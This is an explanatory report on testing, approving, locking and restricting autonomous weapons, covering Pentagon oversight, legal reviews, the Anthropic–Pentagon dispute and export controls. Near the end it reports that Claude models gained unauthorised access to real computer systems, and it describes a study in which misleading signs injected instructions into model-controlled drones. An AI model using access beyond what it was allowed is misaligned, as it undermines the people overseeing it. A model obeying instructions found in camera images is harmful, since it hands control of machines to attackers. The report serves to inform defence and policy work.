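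Scharre's best evidence for keeping people in that position comes from the night of September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would consist of only five missiles and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm, in conditions that the system's testing had evidently not covered.

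Each army could build circuit breakers, which halt a weapon automatically, into its own systems without trusting the other side. For example, a patrol drone might be allowed to return fire once and then have to withdraw until a person released it. The other side could exploit this by provoking the first shot, so commanders will dislike such a rule in wartime. The rule makes most sense in a tense peace, when an accidental battle would be worse than losing a drone.

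### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is largely responsible for checking that weapons tests are honest. Congress created the director's office in 1983 after failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in tests. The American directive makes the office responsible for realistic test standards for autonomous weapons, and for judging whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. The trade-magazine article *Test Subject* describes the office as grading the armed services' homework. The office can't cancel a weapon, but it reports to Congress as well as to the Pentagon's leaders.

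The office has been shrinking since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, Hegseth thought parts of the office's work were redundant and slowed the delivery of the best weapons to the troops. The services had long complained that the office was too cautious, joined programmes too late and took too long over its reports.

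After the staff cuts, funding for testing would also fall. *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), shows $348.7 million for operational test and evaluation in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026. The request for 2027 is $112.4 million, a cut of two-thirds. Congress could reject the cut, and for 2026 it approved about $18 million more than the White House requested, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax.

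*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that the staff cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff said they had taken on too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These are the views of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, but the staffing figures support them. Citing the audit, a letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), says that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 while programmes under oversight fell from 265 to 173, which raised the number of programmes per post from about two to nearly six.

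Outsiders can also see less of the office's work, because by July 31, 2026, it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes the complaints from Congress that followed.

Lawmakers have proposed expanding the office's duties. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would have it ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses, which could show whether a weapon fails as often in use as it did in trials. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in a text dated December 8, has sections on the availability of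 the office's annual reports and on its deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation had abolished.

Hegseth's case is strongest for cheap drones, whose makers may change the design several times before a slow report appears. Faster testing would answer that complaint and keep the independent check. That check was already limited for weapons on the Pentagon's faster development routes. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of these routes, and its staff told the GAO they feared the services could use that route to avoid some tests. The directive's testing rules still apply to an autonomous weapon developed that way, but the service that wants the weapon may be the only one to judge the results.

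## Approving the weapon and controlling later changes

After the trials, someone has to decide whether soldiers may use the weapon. The approval is based on one version of the software, a specific role for the operator, and particular targets and places. If one of these changes and the people responsible for the weapon don't notice, it is no longer under control. It then does things that nobody tested, while everyone still treats it as approved.

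Something similar happened while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX airliner. Its engineers decided to let an automatic system move the tail's stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that a safety analysis sent to the American regulator still gave the smaller figure. By the time of that report, the system had forced two aircraft into dives that killed 346 people.

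The best protection is to tie the approval to an exact version of the weapon and a specific mission. Any change that could affect what the weapon attacks should suspend the approval until somebody has tested the changed weapon, and the records should let someone outside the unit check whether this happened. Existing rules require some of this.

### The legal review

The oldest of these rules is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by design, and whether its users can direct it at a military target.

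Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, lawyers at a Ministry of Defence doctrine centre conduct the reviews, while Sweden uses a delegation that includes medical and technical members as well as lawyers. The United States has not ratified the protocol but has required legal reviews under its own policy since 1974. The service that wants the weapon arranges the review, and the Pentagon's General Counsel is also involved for autonomous weapons that need senior approval.

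The protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews or show them to anyone, and hardly any do. Only a minority of the parties are known to review weapons systematically. Governments have a fair reason to keep reviews secret, since a good review describes what the weapon can't do. But they could publish their procedure, the number of reviews they carry out each year and how often they attach conditions, because this information wouldn't help an enemy much.

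Reviewers can judge a new bullet largely by what it does to a body, and that judgment holds as long as the design stays the same. The lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends much more on where soldiers use it and how often its software makes mistakes. The lawyers reviewing it therefore need the test results, and a sensible verdict will be conditional, such as "lawful against military radars at sea, for up to thirty minutes". The protocol has no rule on whether new software makes an old weapon "new". The ICRC thinks it sometimes does, but each government decides for itself.

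### Senior approval at the Pentagon

The American directive on autonomous weapons adds a check by senior officials to the legal one. The rules described below are from the January 2023 text. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or sped up fielding.

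Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 text, an autonomous weapon needs approval twice.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgment, limits attacks in time and area, and takes account of people who are not targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
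| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Trials cover realistic conditions, and engineers can correct the software quickly. Training and a full legal review are complete, and someone will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use. |

Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously.
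2. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people.
3. Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, with the same limit on targets.
4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design, testing and law. The second exemption is reasonable for a gun that has protected ships for decades. But it also seems to cover Patriot, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, so some of the weapons with the best-documented accidents can be exempt from the most senior review.

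Any of the four officials in the table who hold under-secretary or vice-chairman posts can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in a case of "urgent military need". The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress requires the Pentagon to brief it on changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified document that gives the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out, however, that nobody has to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end.

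### Whether the review restrains anyone

In a 2023 assessment, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the directive inadequate. The officials can waive the review. The directive doesn't define its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", or make clear who decides what is appropriate. It doesn't prohibit any autonomous weapon outright, even one that targets people. It also applies only to the Defense Department, which leaves out the CIA. The assessment also found that the wording had softened. The 2012 version aimed to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence", a phrase it uses six times.

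In 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When asked in 2023 whether any had been through it, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

Defenders reply that critics fault the directive for not being a treaty. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, has described it as a process for deciding about new weapons, neither a ban nor a licence. A US paper for the 2018 CCW talks defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (*DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, 2023) that one aim was to help people inside and outside the Pentagon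 share an understanding of what the directive means.

The defenders are right that no single rule suits every weapon, but a flexible standard is only as good as the decisions people make under it, and those are secret. No reviews had taken place by 2019. The prospect of facing three senior officials may have put developers off, or they may have designed and labelled their weapons to fit the exemptions. A Congressional Research Service report suggested another possible explanation, that the United States wasn't known to be developing such weapons. Annual figures for reviews, refusals and exemptions would help to show which explanation is right.

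### Four changes to one drone

Suppose an army approves a drone that searches a desert for armoured vehicles and shows them to an operator, who confirms each target before the drone attacks. The drone is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. Later the army may also get approval for an autonomous version. The directive treats four possible changes as follows.

| Change | While an operator confirms each target | Once the drone has approval as an autonomous weapon |
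|---|---|---|
| New recognition model | New tests, no senior review | New tests, and senior review if the algorithms differ "substantially" |
| Learning during use | New tests in principle, no senior review | Senior review if what it learns takes it outside the approval |
| Operator no longer confirms | Senior review at both stages | Covered, if the approval allowed for it |
| New target type or place | No senior review, but commanders must keep to the tested use | Senior review if the difference is substantial |

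American policy also requires a legal review when a service modifies such a weapon, whichever column it is in.

**A new recognition model.** The trouble here is the word "substantially". Say a unit's rule is that an update may go ahead without review if it raises the rate of false selections by no more than 10%. Twelve monthly updates that each use up the allowance multiply the rate by

1.1¹² ≈ 3.1.

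A drone that wrongly selected 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 now selects about 3 in 1,000. In the earlier example, with 500 civilian vehicles in the search area and one real target, the share of correct selections falls from 64% to 36%, though no single update broke the rule. The army can prevent this by comparing every new version with the version officials approved, rather than with the one just before it. The evidence is a table showing how each version performed on the same stored pictures. Each test also includes a few hundred new pictures, so that developers can't simply train the software on the test pictures.

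The model that selects targets may not run on the drone itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in the approval process, because one update to a shared targeting program can change the behaviour of many weapons without changing their own software.

A drone that adjusts its recognition model in flight may have a different model after every mission. China's 2018 paper called something close to this "evolution". The directive requires tests of changes but has no separate rule for learning during use. No test range can keep up with a fleet in which each drone is learning something different, so the approval would have to cover everything a drone might learn, which nobody can list.

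Engineers can detect such drift by running a fixed set of pictures through a returned drone and comparing its outputs with those from the day of approval. If learning has changed its output for 1 picture in 1,000, a set of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of showing at least one difference. But this check works only on drones that return. It's much simpler to let drones collect pictures in the field, train a new model at home, test it and send it out as an ordinary update. This delays adaptation by a few days, a real disadvantage against an enemy who changes camouflage every week, but the army launches only drones whose current model it has tested.

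The rule is clearest for changes that remove the confirmation step. A semi-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous needs both approvals, and commanders in the field may not make the change on their own. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is weak because it depends on how the Pentagon *intends* them to work. If only a setting separates the two modes, a unit under pressure can switch the weapon to autonomous mode in a few seconds.

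Logs would show whether people were still confirming each strike. Every strike should have a matching confirmation, with the time and the operator's name. If the typical delay between a proposal and a confirmation drops from eight seconds to a fifth of a second, a script is probably pressing the button. If the delay is one second on every target, people may still be pressing the button but no longer looking at the targets.

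**A new target or place.** Nobody has to touch the software to make this change, so a check of the software won't find it. Patriot is the best example, from an earlier war than the one in which it hit allied aircraft. Its designers expected it to move often, run for a few hours at a time and shoot mainly at aircraft. In the Gulf War of 1991, the army used it in fixed positions, around the clock, against ballistic missiles. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, with an error of about 0.000000095 seconds in each tenth. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error was

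3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

An Iraqi Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. On February 25, a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, looked for a Scud in the wrong part of the sky and did not fire. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli users had warned of the problem two weeks earlier, and the US Army had told its crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, without explaining how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

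The case supports both sides of the argument about speed. A review of the new use might have caught the error, but a faster update would have fixed it, and people can also die while a fix waits for approval. A drone's mission files would show whether its use had changed. A program could compare each file with the approved list of targets, places and durations, and refer any mismatch to someone outside the unit before launch.

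### Locking the software

An army that wants only approved versions to fly can make the drone check for itself. The usual method has four steps:

1. The approving office freezes the software and calculates a short "fingerprint" from it, which changes completely if anyone alters even one character.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key, much as a notary seals a document.
3. At start-up, a protected chip in the drone recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature.
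4. If they don't match, the drone refuses to arm.

The chip should also refuse older versions, since otherwise someone could load one with a known fault and a perfectly valid signature.

The signature has to cover settings and data as well as the program. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file defining the threats its software should look for. Such files had a quicker route to customers than changes to the program, and a mistake in this one crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A weapon's target list, its map and the switch between confirmed and automatic attack are also data, and they matter at least as much as the code.

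A valid signature shows that the approving office signed this version, but the version may still be flawed. In a war, there will also be pressure to give units the signing key so that they can fix their own drones at the front, as Ukrainian workshops do. A compromise would be to use two keys, so that units could sign changes to radio frequencies or flight settings, while only the approving office could sign anything that affects target selection or the operator's role.

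### Logs and incident reports

A useful log contains the software's fingerprint, the mission file, the sensor data behind each target selection, the match score, and everything the operator did, with times. Engineers can then load the same software version and replay the decision, which is often more informative than trying to extract an explanation from a neural network. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, auditors can detect whether anyone has later deleted or rewritten an entry, provided that someone outside the unit keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint.

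Many drones destroy their logs along with themselves, so the launch station has to record what it loaded and where it sent the drone, and a second drone or a later satellite picture has to show what it hit. An army should also encrypt the data the drone carries, which Russia failed to do in Zaporizhzhia.

Incident reports are useful only alongside a count of missions. Suppose the trials gave an upper limit of 1 failure in 1,000 launches. An army that makes 1,000 launches should then expect at most about one failure. If the true rate were at that limit, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.4%, so five would be a good reason to ground the weapon. Setting this threshold in advance helps, because during a campaign there will always be an argument for keeping the weapon in use.

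The calculation fails if crews don't report failures. If they report only one in five, a weapon that fails five times as often as the limit allows will produce about one report per 1,000 launches and appear to meet the limit. American civil aviation has encouraged reporting since 1976 by having NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, collect confidential reports. People who report honest mistakes are also spared some of the penalties. A military system could do the same for near misses, but it couldn't promise immunity for an unlawful attack, and soldiers may not trust the people running it to distinguish the two.

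### What the Senate committee approved

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put several of these measures into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require autonomous weapons to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
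- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, with criteria for testing, and set up a repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy, so it does not simply side with opponents of the weapons. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a further ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", which prohibits little until someone defines those levels.

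Much of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's most useful idea is that an approval would expire after three years, and the weapon would then need a new review as if nobody had ever deployed it. Data on the weapon's use and any later changes would also lead to new tests.

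Other parts of the Coons–Reed bill are weaker. It defines two "levels of human judgment" by the risk to life if the weapon fails, one for little or no risk and one for moderate to high risk, but it doesn't say what a person must do at each level. A "substantially similar variant" would inherit an existing approval, which brings back the problem of many small updates. The bill also exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, provided the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. Making supporters of such a weapon prove that it is safer is a good test. However, the committees' veto may be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983 that Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law.

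The House took a lighter approach. Its draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. In one respect, the draft is broader than the directive. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an amendment covering AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. That would include advisory software such as Maven, the system behind the Minab target list.

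### The negotiated bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the two chambers' negotiated text on December 8, before the final votes. No section heading in the bill's first two parts, which cover weapons purchases, and research and testing, mentions the review of autonomous weapons, manual fallback, target-selection records, the incident repository or the nuclear ban. The Coons–Reed text would amend defence acquisition law, which these bills usually cover in a later part, so the framework's main provisions may have survived there, but this is unconfirmed.

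The section headings in the U.S. House of Representatives' version confirm related measures on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and improvements to an alternative route for testing designated programmes. The House version also includes a "test and evaluation repository", but this is probably not the Senate's collection of failures and near misses, because it belongs to the centre that looks after the Pentagon's test ranges.

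### Faster buying and a new command

While Congress was negotiating, the Pentagon was changing how it buys and organises these weapons. Hegseth had written in a strategy memo of January 9 that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. Guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In November, Hegseth issued instructions meant to shorten approvals for anti-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

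There is a good case for updating weapons quickly. Jammers and camouflage in Ukraine change within weeks, and a drone may be useless by then if its update takes six months to approve. But if engineers write software faster, there will be more versions to check, so the checks have to get faster as well.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan states what the maker may change, how it will test each change and what results it must achieve. Changes within the plan need no new application. A drone's approval could work the same way. Retraining the software on new pictures of the same types of vehicle would fall within the plan, as long as the new version did at least as well as the approved one on a fixed test. New target types, learning in flight and a smaller role for the operator would always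 fall outside it.

The largest change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30. It would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

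A single headquarters could make control easier by keeping one list of approved versions, holding the signing keys and noticing when units in different services report the same fault. But the memo describes its mission as building uncrewed weapons rapidly and in large numbers, and the headquarters is seeking purchasing powers like those of a service. A Senate staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the committee's draft would also give a similar command some authority over testing. The organisation that most wants a weapon would then help to buy and test it, at a time when the Pentagon's independent test office has lost most of its staff.

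The 2023 directive isn't written for such a body. It requires the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit autonomous weapons for senior review. Other combatant commands only have to use weapons as approved and not modify them without permission. A command that develops its own weapons would need to be in the first group. The memo sets out a plan to consult Congress about the new powers by the end of December, but adds that if no legislation follows, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command could therefore start buying weapons before Congress has decided who should check them.

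## Controlling who can build, adapt or take over such weapons

The Pentagon can test every update to its own weapons and lock their software. It has much less power over what its suppliers will sell, what other armies and armed groups can buy, and what an enemy can steal or hack. Limits imposed from outside matter most where nobody checks weapons carefully, but they are also hardest to enforce there.

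### Anthropic's two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which in autumn 2025 told the company to remove every restriction on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

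The company did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but said it had not accepted.

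On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March.

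Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, justified the label in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained that it wanted a role in approving operations. The complaint had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction, and no commander would want to depend on that. The warning was much weaker. Anthropic's restrictions were only terms in a contract, and the court found that the company could not see the military's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model it had already delivered.

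Courts ruled in opposite ways on the designations made under the two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

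The second law defines the risk more broadly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product even if its intentions are good. It also held that the lack of a remote off switch was not decisive, because Anthropic trains each new version and the military can't use an old one indefinitely. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception and did not cover a company that openly enforces its terms.

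The courts' findings about the technology conflict less than their verdicts do. Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, but it does shape the next one. The military tests each version before approving it, but testing can't prove that a model will never refuse an order. The fear of an unexpected refusal is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

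On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the second designation stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it.

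### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's public usage policies from October 2025 forbid customers from using its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and require the company's approval for national security work, but the military has separate terms. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI lists directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines". But the contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes, and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

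That exception is narrow, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A weapon that had passed the senior review might well comply. OpenAI relies more on practical safeguards, running its models only in data centres and keeping its own engineers involved. A model in a data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still choose the drone's targets before launch.

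Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Maven, which then analysed drone video. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and its current AI principles don't mention weapons. They commit the company to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's agreement for classified work allows its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says that the system is not intended for use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

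OpenAI's public rules are therefore stricter than Google's, but both companies' military terms largely defer to American law and Pentagon policy. Of the three companies' restrictions, only Anthropic's clearly ruled out something the government considered legal.

### Whether suppliers or governments should decide

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know how their products fail. A crane maker can state a maximum load without telling the builder what to build. Similarly, Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models and did not second-guess the military's expertise.

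The "lawful use" standard also depends on what the law restricts, and the United States has no statute that bans autonomous weapons. Its main rule is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can change, so the Pentagon, as the customer, partly decides what the clause permits.

The argument for letting elected governments decide, rather than companies, is that voters can hold them accountable. They can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court's majority likewise wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. Letting companies set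 the rules also creates a practical problem, because an army with five suppliers could face five sets of rules, any of which might change with a new owner.

This is a strong argument against letting a company approve operations, but it only weakly supports punishing one that declines a sale. A refusal doesn't stop a buyer who can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did the same day. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the dispute isn't simply between the military and technology companies. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Suppliers in that position have a reason to keep quiet about what their models can't do, which a careful buyer needs to know.

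Congress is also elected, and it could pass limits that bind both the Pentagon and every supplier. Some members have proposed such limits, but Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find important gaps in the proposals. Until Congress passes such a law, a supplier's refusal can delay a weapon only if no competitor has a comparable product.

### Chips and software that anyone can buy

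Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods from rivals. American rules on AI chips rely largely on a performance score, roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for many destinations. The most powerful computer in Nvidia's Jetson Orin range, which Tom's Hardware identified in the Zaporizhzhia drone, performs about 138 trillion 8-bit operations a second by the measure the rules use. Its score is

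138 × 8 ≈ 1,100.

A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many gaming laptops.

Separate sanctions forbid the sale of such electronics to Russia whatever their score, but traders in other countries buy them legally and send them on. The sanctions still raise prices. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland, found that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024 for sales to Russia, compared with 9% for sales elsewhere.

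An army will pay that premium for a cheap part that makes a large difference. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits its target 15% of the time under jamming, so that each hit costs about $6,700. A $250 computer that raises the hit rate to 75% brings this down to

1,250 / 0.75 ≈ $1,700.

If smuggling adds 87% to the computer's price, each hit costs about $2,000. The computer would have to cost $4,000, sixteen times its normal price, for the army to do as well without it.

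Software is even harder to control. American export rules generally exempt code that anyone may download, and nobody can recall copies once people have them. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, its drones used ArduPilot, an autopilot that volunteers develop and give away.

Controls work better on things that few companies make, such as complete military drones, good thermal cameras and the large chips used to train the most capable models, or on things that an army needs in bulk. An army that needs 100,000 identical small computers has to find a supplier, who will notice the order, whereas a group that needs only ten can buy them in a shop. But a shortage can also make an army's weapons less predictable, because an army that can't get its usual part may fit an untested substitute.

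### General-purpose models that operate robots

Making a weapon autonomous used to take specialists, who had to collect thousands of labelled pictures, train a recognition program and connect it to the controls. A general-purpose model can already recognise many objects from a written description, and can write much of the software that connects recognition to the controls.

These models can now operate some machines directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested how well several of them could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Robots do much better at one repeated job in a familiar place. Google DeepMind reports in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

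Neither test involved a weapon, and a machine that fails 39 times in 100 would not pass any serious military trial. But someone who doesn't care whom a weapon hits doesn't need it to pass a trial, so easier tools help careless users sooner than careful ones.

A supplier's power to prevent this depends on how the user gets the model.

| How the user gets the model | What the supplier can still do |
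|---|---|
| Through the supplier's own online service | Monitor requests, refuse them and close the account |
| Installed on the customer's secure network | Enforce the contract and withhold the next version |
| As a file anyone can download | Almost nothing |

Claude's military version belongs in the second row. The supplier has the most control in the first row, but a drone that relied on an online model would need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A developer can instead use the online model in advance, to write code or label pictures for a smaller program that runs on the drone. The supplier would then have to spot a weapons project among requests that look much like those for a civilian one, such as a farmer's drone that counts cattle.

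Downloadable models are also improving, so leading companies that refuse to help build such weapons can do little more than delay them. As software becomes less of an obstacle, the main ones left are obtaining explosives and having the skill to assemble and launch the weapon safely. Governments have controlled explosives for much longer than chips, and they are better at it.

### Taking over someone else's weapon

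An enemy who can't build an autonomous weapon may be able to hijack one. A 2018 GAO audit of American weapons under development described a two-person test team that broke into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Many of these weapons will remain in service for decades.

Authentication is the first defence. The operator's station and the weapon share a secret key. The station uses the key to calculate a short code from each command, and the weapon ignores any command whose code is wrong. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who tries 1,000 codes a second for an hour makes 3.6 million guesses and has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of forging a command. With a 64-bit code, the chance is about 1 in 5 trillion.

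Each command also needs a number that the weapon accepts only once. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine order to resume an attack and transmit it again later. As with stop commands, every weapon should have its own key. Even then, the code proves only that a command came from a station with the key, and an enemy may be operating that station.

The other defence is to separate systems, so that an intruder in one can't reach the next. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed the danger of not doing this when they broke into a Jeep through its entertainment system and interfered with the transmission and brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In a weapon, the computer that handles video or maps should have no way to issue a firing command.

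Separation is harder when one general-purpose model both reads the camera picture and gives the orders, because the model may treat words in the picture as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) placed misleading signs in view of robots and drones controlled by such models. Against a program that tracks objects from the air, the signs worked in up to 95% of attempts. The attacks required no access to the software, so authentication would not have stopped them. A geofence that the model can't change would still limit where the machine could go.

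AI may also do the hacking. Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that existing AI tools could already carry out almost every stage of a cyberattack, but were weak at making reliable decisions about the final objective. They expect governments to field such agents before testing them fully, partly because an automatic counterattack could deter enemies at much lower cost than nuclear weapons. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These were not attacks on weapons, but they make the technical part of Dubber and Lazar's argument more plausible. Dubber and Lazar's remedies include manual backups for essential services. An army could do the same by keeping some weapons that don't connect to any network.

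### The argument of "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill politicians and students by the thousand. Russell argues that autonomous weapons are scalable because, if nobody has to supervise each weapon, the number of victims no longer depends on how many people are willing to take part in the killing.

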